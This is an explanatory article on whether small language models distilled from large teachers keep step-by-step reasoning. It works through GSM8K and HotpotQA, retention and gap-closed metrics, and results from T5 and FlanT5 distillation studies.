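# Do distilled language models keep step-by-step reasoning? GSM8K and HotpotQA as tests

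## Distillation, chains of thought and the two benchmarks

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money, since a language model with a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) runs on much cheaper hardware than one with hundreds of billions. In recent years this output has often included the reasoning that the teacher writes out before giving an answer. Students trained this way write out reasoning of their own, and on some tests they get more answers right. It is harder to tell whether they have learned to reason in several steps or only to produce similar-looking text along with more correct answers. Researchers often investigate this with two sets of questions, GSM8K, which consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions are each designed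 to require combining two facts.

### From soft labels to reasoning traces

The standard account of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who worked with classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of several classes. The last layer of a classifier turns a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ into a probability $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

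The sum runs over all classes $j$, and $T$ is a "temperature", normally 1; a higher $T$ spreads the probability more evenly. An ordinary training label gives only the right class, but the teacher's relative probabilities for the wrong classes also contain information about how it generalises. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature until the small probabilities were large enough to affect the student's training, then trained the student to match the resulting "soft targets".

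On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. In a further run, the smaller network's training data contained no 3s. After one correction to its built-in bias against that class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. So distillation can pass on more than the training examples contain, at least for digits.

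A language model is a classifier that runs over and over. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a student can try to match the teacher's probabilities position by position. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{v} P_T(v)\,\bigl[\log P_T(v) - \log P_S(v)\bigr]$$

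The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $P_T(v)$ and $P_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to $v$ as the next token. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Swapping the teacher and student changes the result, as Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) point out in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*. The order above is called the forward KL, and the swapped order is called the reverse KL.

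Suppose, for example, that the teacher splits its probability evenly between two ways of beginning the next sentence, while the student puts 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is about 1.61 and the reverse KL about 0.64. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for neglecting something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL penalizes this less, but it also penalizes the student for writing what the teacher rarely would. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, stress that choosing the direction of the KL is separate from choosing whose text to compare the two models on. That text can come from the teacher or, in on-policy distillation, from the student, with the teacher scoring it token by token.

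Even when a student is trained to match its teacher one token at a time, one wrong word early in a sentence can lead to errors in everything after it. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted student translation models to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. There are too many possible sentences to sum over, so they replaced the distribution with one sentence, roughly the most probable one that a search through the teacher's output could find. They trained a teacher, had it write an output for every training input, and trained the student on those outputs as if a person had written them. The approximation looks crude, since the single sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German-to-English experiments, but it worked. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in translation quality.

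A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each arithmetic problem so that the model would write out its own steps in the same way. The largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K. Two control experiments suggest that the content of the steps mattered. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps.

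Models well below 100 billion parameters got no benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote chains that Wei and colleagues describe as "fluent but illogical". If examples in a prompt cannot get sound steps out of a small model, the obvious alternative is to train it on a large model's steps, which is called chain-of-thought distillation.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual procedure. It starts from a set of problems $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$. For each problem the teacher writes a reasoning trace $r_i$ (one particular written chain of thought) and an answer $a_i$. A filter then keeps only the set $K$ of cases where the teacher's answer is right:

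$$K = \{\, i : a_i = y_i \,\}$$

The student trains on what remains by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in K} \log P_S(r_i, a_i \mid x_i)$$

where $P_S(r_i, a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student, given problem $x_i$, writes exactly that trace and that answer. This is the recipe of Kim and Rush with reasoning in the place of translations. Most work of this kind uses the teacher's text and not its token probabilities, for two practical reasons that Kajitsuka and colleagues give: companies that sell access to a model often withhold the probabilities, and models from different families cut text into different tokens, so that the two distributions do not line up.

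The loss has a property that matters for everything that follows. A model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm of the probability of a whole trace is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P_S(r_i, a_i \mid x_i) = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P_S(w_t \mid x_i, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

with $w_1,\dots,w_L$ the tokens of trace and answer in order. Every token has the same weight. The number that settles the problem counts for as much as the "so" or "therefore" in front of it, and a student can bring the loss down a good way by picking up the teacher's phrasing.

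### GSM8K

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) because the language models of the time were poor at multi-step arithmetic. It contains about 8,500 word problems written by people. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* gives the exact split as 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps, nearly all of them addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. Each also comes with a written solution, so the training set includes human reasoning traces.

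To check the problems, other workers solved each one again, and the team fixed or discarded those where the answers differed. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, so a perfect score means little more than a score of 98% or 99%.

In one published example, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get?

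1. Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen.
2. A dozen is 12, so 8 dozen are 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
3. Among 16 people that is 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

The second step uses a fact that the problem leaves out, the size of a dozen, and each step needs the result of the one before. In the data file, the final number is on its own line after four hash marks. A scoring program compares this number with the last number in the model's output. If the model's number is 6, the problem counts as solved, regardless of the steps before it.

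Writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters on full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. Scores were low in 2021 even for the largest models, but the benchmark now does little to separate strong ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) counts GSM8K among the tests that many models have largely saturated. Distillation research still uses it because there is still room for a gap between a small student's score and its teacher's, although a high score can drop when someone rewrites the problems.

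### HotpotQA

GSM8K problems contain everything needed to solve them, apart from facts like the size of a dozen. HotpotQA tests whether a system can find facts and connect them. To build it, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both. The dataset has 112,779 of these multi-hop questions, which should take two or more facts to answer.

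HotpotQA questions come in two kinds. A bridge question requires identifying an intermediate person or thing that the question does not name. A comparison question compares two named things, for instance whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members (they did). Comparison questions with a yes-or-no answer are a weaker test because a guess is right about half the time.

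Answering one of the bridge questions means naming the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The first hop is to the paragraph on Mother Love Bone, where the singer Andrew Wood is said to have died only days before the planned release of "Apple", the group's debut. Wood is the bridge to the second hop, a paragraph on "Return to Olympus", the only album by the band Malfunkshun. It came out after the death of the band's lead singer Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", so the answer is Malfunkshun.

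The crowd workers also marked the sentences that a reader needs to reach the answer, which Yang and colleagues call supporting facts. This example has five, two from one paragraph and three from the other. GSM8K has nothing that a program can check in the same way.

HotpotQA has two official settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten shuffled paragraphs, two that the crowd worker saw and eight that a keyword search returned for the question. In the full-wiki setting, it has to find the paragraphs itself among the opening paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles. Large language models are also tested in a third, closed-book setting, where they get no documents and answer from what they memorised in training. The development set and the two test sets each contain 7,405 questions. Yang and colleagues filled these sets with questions that their own 2018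 model could not answer both confidently and correctly, and put the easier ones into the training data.

Scoring uses two measures. Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer agrees with the reference apart from trivial differences such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision $P$, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that the system produced:

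$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The answer "rock band Malfunkshun" has an exact match of 0. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.5. Language models often answer in full sentences, so their exact match and F1 scores can differ widely because of format alone.

Yang and colleagues also proposed joint scores, which require both the right answer and the right supporting facts. In the distractor setting, their model reached an exact match of 45.46 on answers and a joint exact match of 12.04. The joint score is lower partly because a system has to pick exactly the sentences that the crowd worker picked, and people reached a joint exact match of only 52.30. Most later work reports the answer scores alone. There is also some doubt about how many of the questions need two hops. A hand count in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that 27 out of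 100 bridge questions did.

### How much of the teacher's score the student keeps

Papers on distillation tend to describe a student as keeping some percentage of its teacher's performance. That percentage can stand for two different quantities. The retention ratio divides the student's score by the teacher's on the same test. Gap closed divides the student's gain from distillation by the distance it had to make up. Write $t$ for the teacher's score, $s_0$ for the student's before distillation and $s_1$ for the student's afterwards:

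$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{s_1}{t} \qquad\qquad \text{gap closed} = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{t - s_0}$$

If a hypothetical teacher scores 90 and distillation raises a student's score from 50 to 70, the retention ratio is 70/90, or 78%, but the share of the gap closed is 20/40, or 50%. The retention ratio is higher because it includes the 50 points the student scored before distillation. Those points alone give a ratio of 50/90, or 56%.

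In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, ten networks voting together classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, a single network with ordinary training 58.9%, and a single distilled network 60.8%. Retention is 99.5%, but the ordinary network reached 96.4% of the ten networks' accuracy without distillation. Gap closed, with the ordinary network as the starting point, is 86%, and it better reflects the effect of distillation.

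Gap closed can also be negative. In mathematics experiments with recent Qwen students, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation made most of them worse. A student that falls from 70 to 65 with a teacher at 90 still has a retention ratio of 72%, but its gap closed is −25%. Readers can't see this drop if a paper omits the student's earlier score. But gap closed becomes erratic when teacher and student start close together, because it then divides by a small, uncertain number.

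The uncertainty comes from the limited number of test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share $\bar s$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 85% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K:

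$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1319}} \approx 0.0098, \qquad 1.96 \times 0.0098 \approx 0.019$$

The score is thus 85%, plus or minus about 2 points. The difference between two models near that level has a wider margin, about 2.7 points if one treats the two results as independent. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead. Models tend to miss the same questions, and the paired comparison removes that shared part of the noise. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 1.9 points. These margins don't include variation between training runs, and a second student trained from a different random start may well score differently.

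The formula understates the uncertainty in small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and they advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred. They recommend an older alternative, the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples. A program can easily mark thousands of questions, but when a person has to read reasoning traces one at a time, the sample is more typically 50 or 100.

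### Scores for answers, a question about steps

GSM8K and HotpotQA are usually scored on the final answer alone, so the scores don't directly measure whether a distilled student keeps step-by-step reasoning. The filter in chain-of-thought distillation also checks only the answer, keeping any trace that ends in the right one. As a result, the steps may go unchecked both in the traces a student trains on and in its own test responses.

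A model can reach a correct answer without reasoning correctly. On the GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies, a student model could write that she baked 4 batches and then 2 more, and that 4 + 2 = 6. This has nothing to do with the problem, but it would be marked correct because the answer is 6. On HotpotQA, a model could name Malfunkshun because it remembers that Andrew Wood sang in that band, without using the clue about "Apple".

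Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some of their models' solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem. The steps were correct in 48 of them, and in the other two the model had reached the answer by coincidence. The Wilson interval for 48 out of 50 runs from about 87% to 99%, so for that model a right answer was decent evidence of right steps. The same may not hold for a student a hundredth of that size that was trained specifically to write text that looks like a good solution.

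The answer score can also understate how well a model reasons. When Wei and colleagues read 50 traces with wrong answers, they judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. Reading the steps has limits too, because every step in a trace can be valid even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Wei and colleagues left open how the written steps relate to the computation inside the model.

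## T5 students taught by PaLM: separating reasoning from arithmetic on GSM8K

Small models are bad at arithmetic, so scoring only their final answers is especially likely to understate how well they reason. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) scored their students on GSM8K twice, once on the text as written and once after a calculator program had redone the arithmetic. The students were Google's T5 models, the largest of which, T5 XXL, has 11 billion parameters. The main teacher was Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion.

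### Training on PaLM's traces

The procedure had four steps:

1. They set aside the last tenth of GSM8K's training problems for choosing the best version of each student. That left 6,725.
2. They gave PaLM each problem after eight worked examples. In an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt the answer comes last. Here it came straight after the question, so the right number was already in the prompt when PaLM wrote the steps.
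3. They threw out every trace that ended in a wrong answer, which left 5,337.
4. They fine-tuned T5 on the rest, meaning that they continued the training of a model that had already learned from general text.

In the paper's sample problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The trace gives the cans' total of 6 balls in words, then the equation "5 + 6 = 11" and the answer, 11.

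Showing PaLM the answer raised the share of correct traces from 59.98% to 79.37%. Magister and colleagues compared some traces written with and without the answer, and found that most of the benefit came from PaLM fixing a wrong or missing step, rather than copying the answer onto the end of the same faulty reasoning. PaLM also still got a fifth of the problems wrong with the answer in the prompt, which is further evidence against simple copying. But Magister and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,337 traces were faulty.

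Quite a few of PaLM's traces may have reached the right answer through faulty steps. In a similar experiment, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 as the teacher. A hand check of 170 traces that had reached the right answer to multiple-choice puzzles about dates found faulty or misleading steps in about 28%. Removing those traces lowered the best student's score from 60.36% to 54.95%, apparently because it left fewer examples. With equal numbers of examples, training on the clean traces gave better results. The test had only 111 questions, so both differences are uncertain.

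### GSM8K with and without a calculator

The baseline is T5 XXL trained on the answers to the 6,725 problems, without reasoning steps. Magister and colleagues also trained students on traces from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Both teachers, PaLM and GPT-3, were prompted with eight examples and had no training on the benchmark.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | With calculator (%) |
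|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL, answers only | 8.11 | – |
| T5 XXL, human-written solutions | 19.94 | 26.99 |
| T5 XXL, GPT-3 traces | 18.42 | 33.06 |
| T5 XXL, PaLM traces | 21.99 | 38.21 |
| GPT-3 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| PaLM | 56.90 | 58.60 |

PaLM's traces raised the number of solved problems from 107 to 290 out of 1,319, far more than the choice of test questions could explain. The retention ratios without and with the calculator are

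$$\frac{21.99}{56.90} \approx 39\% \qquad\qquad \frac{38.21}{58.60} \approx 65\%$$

and the gap closed, without the calculator, is

$$\frac{21.99 - 8.11}{56.90 - 8.11} \approx 28\%$$

With GPT-3 as the teacher the retention ratios are almost the same, 39% and 67%.

The calculator works through the student's text from the start. It recomputes the left side of each equation, puts the result on the right, and carries the correction into later equations. Magister and colleagues give the example of a student that writes "5 + 5 = 11. 11 * 2 = 22":

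1. The calculator works out 5 + 5 and replaces the 11 with 10.
2. The next equation starts from the wrong 11, so it becomes 10 * 2.
3. The result, 20, replaces the 22.

If the right answer is 20, the problem now counts as solved.

On GSM8K the calculator corrected 214 of the 1,029 problems that the student had got wrong (a net figure, since it can also spoil right answers). PaLM gained less than 2 points from it, so weak arithmetic is mostly the student's problem. The gap between the two models shrank from 34.9 points to 20.4, which means that roughly two fifths of the student's shortfall was arithmetic that a calculator can repair. The rest remained even when every written equation was worked out correctly, presumably because the student had misread the problem, skipped a step or picked the wrong operation. Some of it may still be arithmetic, because the calculator can't fix a sum that the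 student does in words, such as the contents of Roger's cans.

The calculator doesn't test whether the equations are the right ones for the problem, and Magister and colleagues report no hand check of the students' steps. The calculator raised the student's score by 16 points when it had learned from PaLM's traces, but by only 7 when it had learned from human-written solutions. The scores can't show whether PaLM's traces taught the student to set up problems better or just to write equations in a form that the calculator could read.

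Another difficulty is that the baseline has no calculator score, because a student that writes only an answer shows no calculations to recompute. Such a student has to do all the arithmetic internally, and may fail on problems that it could have set up correctly. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested setting up a problem and doing the arithmetic separately on GSM8K, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For a problem in which Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes, the models had to write the expression 12 × (50/60) in one test and evaluate the given expression in another.

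Without a chain of thought, the models were better at writing the expression than at computing it. When four of them wrote out steps, their accuracy at computing rose by 58.7 points on average. Their accuracy at writing the expression rose by 17.6 points, and by only 6.7 when letters replaced the numbers. Cheng and colleagues did not test T5, but if it behaves the same way, much of the rise from 8.11% to 21.99% could come from doing the arithmetic one step at a time, with little change in how well the student understands the problems.

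On MAWPS, a collection of easier arithmetic word problems, the student trained on PaLM's traces scored 70.41% unaided and 88.22% with the calculator, compared with 93.66% for PaLM with the calculator. Most of the gap between the unaided student and PaLM therefore came from arithmetic. On GSM8K, where a solution can take eight steps, the gap that remains with the calculator is much larger.

### Fewer traces and smaller students

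Magister and colleagues also trained T5 XXL on random subsets of PaLM's traces. It scored 6.29% with 213 traces, 11.22% with 1,067 and 21.99% with all 5,337. Each fivefold increase nearly doubled the score, with no sign of levelling off, so part of the gap to PaLM may be due to too few examples. T5 XXL also scored higher when trained on 1,067 traces than on 6,725 bare answers, though this comparison favors traces a bit because each one contains far more text than an answer.

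The next table gives GSM8K scores for all five sizes of T5.

| Student | Parameters | Answers only (%) | PaLM traces (%) | Traces and calculator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Small | 60 million | 3.34 | 7.05 | 13.12 |
| T5 Base | 220 million | 4.17 | 7.96 | 20.17 |
| T5 Large | 700 million | 4.40 | 9.70 | 22.21 |
| T5 XL | 3 billion | 6.67 | 12.13 | 24.34 |
| T5 XXL | 11 billion | 8.11 | 21.99 | 38.21 |

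Training on reasoning traces helped at every model size. T5 Base trained on traces did about as well as T5 XXL trained on answers, with a fiftieth of the parameters. The calculator multiplied T5 Base's score by 2.5 and T5 XXL's by 1.7, so bad arithmetic limits the smaller model more. With the calculator, moving from Base to XL added only 4 points, while moving from XL to XXL added 14. Magister and colleagues report no repeat runs, so it is hard to know how reliable that 14-point gain is.

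In Ho and colleagues' experiments, traces barely helped on GSM8K. Their largest student, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 6.75% after training on traces and 6.14% after training on answers, a difference of eight problems. T5 Base did worse with traces, scoring 3.18% compared with 5.00% after training on answers.

The teaching material probably explains some of this. Ho and colleagues prompted their teacher to think step by step but gave it no worked examples. It solved about 40% of the problems, which would have left roughly 3,000 traces. A length limit also cut about 30% of its GSM8K traces short. On MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, the same 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 33.33% when trained on traces and 15.00% when trained on answers alone. The score with traces dropped to 21.39% when no test problem shared a template with a training problem, so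 some of the gain on MultiArith came from familiarity with the wording.

Ho and colleagues also read samples of their student models' output. They found sound multi-step reasoning spoiled by arithmetic errors, which fits the calculator result. But they judged that the correct answers on GSM8K were usually correct "only by chance". That is easy to believe at a score of 7% but less likely at 22%, and nobody has published a count of how many of the T5 students' correct answers were reached by chance.

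### Longer inputs than in training

If a student has learned a procedure, it should also work on longer inputs. Magister and colleagues tested this with last-letter concatenation, in which "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". They trained T5 XXL on two-word inputs and tested it on three and four words. It scored 0% on both, whether it was trained on traces or on answers. PaLM scored 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four.

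Poor traces can't be the reason. PaLM had reproduced the intended wording in all but one case, so Magister and colleagues generated the training traces from a fixed template, and the student fitted them well. The task isn't beyond T5 either, since a T5 model with 700 million parameters got 52% in the experiments of Ho and colleagues, where training and test names came from the same pool. T5 XXL seems to have learned only a routine for two words.

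The student did better on a second task, which describes people who each flip a coin or leave it alone and asks whether the coin is still heads up. After training on examples with two people, T5 XXL scored 86.70% on examples with three people when trained with traces and 13.10% when trained on answers only. Guessing would give about 50%, so the answers-only student must have learned a shortcut that fails when the number of people changes. With four people, the advantage of traces disappeared, and the scores were 70.50% with traces and 73.80% with answers only.

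### The StrategyQA result

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. The student gets no documents, so it must recall the facts as well as combine them. That makes the task closer to closed-book HotpotQA than to GSM8K.

Magister and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of the T5 result. In their discussion, training on traces for 1,319 of the 1,648 training examples raises T5 XXL from 68.12% to 71.98%. In their results table, 71.98% is the score of a student trained on human-written reasoning for all 1,648 examples. The student trained on PaLM's 1,319 traces scored 67.15%, slightly below the baseline, and the one trained on GPT-3's traces scored 63.77%. The table is very probably right, because they also write that the human-written reasoning worked best. The version they published in 2023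 still contains the contradiction, although they revised other numbers, including a MAWPS score that fell from 94.50% to 70.41%.

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 207 questions. If so, the baseline got 141 right and the student with PaLM's traces got 139, which is no measurable difference. Even the student with human-written reasoning got only eight more right than the baseline. PaLM scored 77.8%, so the retention ratio for its student looks respectable at 86%, but the gap closed is −10%.

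Magister and colleagues suggest that a small model hasn't memorised enough facts. That would limit any student's score, but the baseline lacked the same facts and did just as well without traces. Ho and colleagues found a clearer loss on 687 StrategyQA questions, where their 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 65.21% after training on answers and 55.02% after training on traces. Their teacher scored 53.57%, barely better than guessing, so its traces can't have been very good. Writing out steps may also do some harm when the student is unsure of the facts, because a false statement early in the trace can lead it to the wrong answer. That risk should be smaller on GSM8K, where the problem supplies most of the facts.

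### GSM8K scores since 2022

Small models now score far higher on GSM8K. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) describes models that share T5's basic design, in which one network reads the input and a second writes the output. After light training by distillation, the model with 270 million parameters in each network scores 36.5%. This is close to T5 XXL's score with a calculator, though the model is less than a tenth of the size. The versions with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters in each network score 72.1% and 88.6%.

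Distillation doesn't account for all of this. The largest T5Gemma 2 model scored 44.0% before that final round, after training on about two trillion tokens that included mathematics. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, gave several small models the same final training on collections of worked reasoning. What a model had learned beforehand mattered more than its size. Their own model, with 950 million parameters, reached 68.5%, while SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion, reached 50.5%.

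*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case. A Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K after training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output. Thirteen numbers are far too few to hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. When a recent student scores well on GSM8K after distillation, the teacher's traces may likewise have brought out something the student could already do. T5 XXL is a better test of teaching in this respect, because it solved only 8% of the test problems even after training on 6,725 problems with their answers.

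## FlanT5 students taught by GPT-3.5: better at GSM8K, worse elsewhere

In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that their distilled students got better at arithmetic, but their scores on a broad set of other reasoning tasks collapsed. A student's GSM8K score therefore doesn't show how distillation affected its other abilities.

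The students were FlanT5 models, T5 models that Google had trained further to follow written instructions. They came in four sizes, from 250 million to 11 billion parameters. The teacher was code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI with probably at least 175 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues reasoned that a large model has enough capacity for many tasks, while a small one has to spread its limited capacity across them. They thought a small model might do well at one task if it gave up some of its general ability, and they called this specialization.

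### Training on 130,000 solutions

Fu and colleagues had the teacher write 40 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and kept every one that ended in the right answer. This left about 130,000 traces, or roughly 17 per problem, compared with 5,337 in Magister and colleagues' experiments.

Fu and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, by minimising the KL divergence between the two. OpenAI's service returned only the five most probable tokens at each position, so they set the probability of every other token to zero. This lost little, since the top five probabilities usually added up to nearly 1. The student's training loss fell faster and further than with the teacher's text alone, but its accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems was about the same, evidently because the probabilities added little to what the 130,000 written solutions already contained.

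GPT-3.5 and T5 cut text into different tokens, so the program first had to work out which teacher token corresponds to which student token. It did this by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building on the answers to smaller ones. Write $s_i$ for the teacher's $i$-th token, $t_j$ for the student's $j$-th token, and $c(s_i,t_j)$ for the number of single-character changes that turn one into the other. The lowest cost of matching the first $i$ teacher tokens with the first $j$ student tokens is

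$$f(i,j) = c(s_i,t_j) + \min\{\,f(i-1,j),\; f(i,j-1),\; f(i-1,j-1)\,\}$$

The program pairs the latest token in the teacher's text with the latest in the student's, then adds their mismatch to the lowest total mismatch of any alignment leading to that pair. To reach the pair, it may have moved forward one token in the teacher's text, the student's text, or both. Moving forward in only one text lets a single token match several tokens in the other.

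Suppose that the teacher's tokens are "6" and "eggs", and the student's are "6", "egg" and "s":

1. Pairing "6" with "6" costs 0.
2. Pairing "eggs" with "egg" costs 1, for the missing letter.
3. Pairing "eggs" with "s" as well costs 3, which brings the total to 4.

Pairing "egg" with "6" instead would bring the total to 6, so the program rejects it. Because "6" matches one token on each side, the student trains on the teacher's five probabilities at that position. "egg" and "s" have no single matching token, so the student trains to give each a probability of 1.

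### Arithmetic up, BIG-Bench Hard down

Fu and colleagues measured general ability with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 difficult tasks such as working out dates and judging what caused an event. They prompted the models once for the answer only and once for a chain of thought. The table gives the smallest and largest students' scores, in percent, before and after distillation.

| Test | 250 million | 11 billion | Teacher |
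|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.0 → 13.4 | 16.1 → 27.1 | 63.1 |
| MultiArith | 7.0 → 29.7 | 51.7 → 63.0 | 95.8 |
| ASDiv | 4.2 → 20.9 | 36.5 → 37.6 | 80.4 |
| SVAMP | 3.8 → 14.2 | 39.7 → 35.6 | 76.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | 24.2 → 3.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 56.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 25.9 → 0.1 | 41.8 → 0.0 | 73.9 |

The GSM8K scores come from about 800 problems, because Fu and colleagues set aside 500 test problems to choose among versions of each student. The 11-billion-parameter student gained 11.0 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. That student closed 23% of the gap to the teacher, and the 250-million-parameter student closed 17%.

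MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP are also collections of arithmetic word problems. Fu and colleagues call them out-of-distribution because they involve different things, such as dogs and cats instead of GSM8K's apples and bananas, which is a mild change. Fu and colleagues also used held-out problems from these three collections to choose which version of each student to report, and this biases the scores slightly upward.

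The 250-million-parameter student improved on MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP by 10 to 23 points. The 11-billion-parameter student gained 11.3 points on MultiArith and only 1.1 on ASDiv, and it lost 4.1 on SVAMP. The SVAMP loss may be chance, since with 500 test problems the margin of error is about 6 points if the two results are treated as independent. But a student that had become better at word problems in general should have gained on SVAMP, and this result shows no sign of that.

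Fu and colleagues point out that their largest student averaged 40.8% on the four arithmetic tests, compared with 35.9% for the much larger LaMDA. By the same calculation, this FlanT5 model averaged 36.0% before distillation, so it already matched LaMDA, and distillation added about 5 points.

They also attribute their lead over Magister and colleagues on GSM8K mostly to starting from FlanT5, but their other results suggest that the amount of training data mattered more. On held-out GSM8K problems, a 3-billion-parameter student reached 23.8% when it started as FlanT5 and 20.6% when it started as plain T5. Plain T5 of that size had reached only 12.13% with PaLM's much smaller set of traces. Some of the gap between the two plain T5 results may come from the change of teacher.

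### Learning from examples in the prompt

Whether a student can still learn from worked examples in its prompt depends on the format of its training data. Fu and colleagues prepared GSM8K in four formats, with or without four solved examples before the problem, and with or without a chain of thought in the solutions. They then compared 3-billion-parameter students trained with examples to those trained without them.

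The student trained only with examples in the prompt could solve new GSM8K problems with or without them. The student trained without examples got better at solving problems from the question alone but gradually lost the ability to use examples, probably because its training never rewarded it for attending to earlier problems in the prompt.

For their main results, Fu and colleagues mixed the formats to keep both abilities, but the students' chain-of-thought scores on BIG-Bench Hard still fell to zero. Training the students to use arithmetic examples evidently didn't preserve their ability to follow examples of other tasks.

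### Was the student too small?

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to limited capacity, arguing that a small network can get better at arithmetic only by getting worse at something else. The answer-only results partly fit this explanation, since the 11-billion-parameter student kept 41% of its BIG-Bench Hard score and the 250-million-parameter student kept 13%. But the 3-billion-parameter student kept only 8%. With a chain of thought, every size fell to 0.3% or less, although the largest student has 44 times as many parameters as the smallest.

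The timing also fits poorly with the idea that learning arithmetic displaced the students' other abilities, which should then have declined as arithmetic improved. Fu and colleagues tested their students at intervals during training, and the chain-of-thought score was already zero at the first check, after 10,000 to 20,000 of the 130,000 traces. Arithmetic improved gradually over the rest of the run.

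A score of zero is also suspiciously low, because many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer a fixed choice of answers, and a model answering at random would get a fair number right. The students had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could recognise, perhaps because they were trained on 130,000 solutions that all end in a number.

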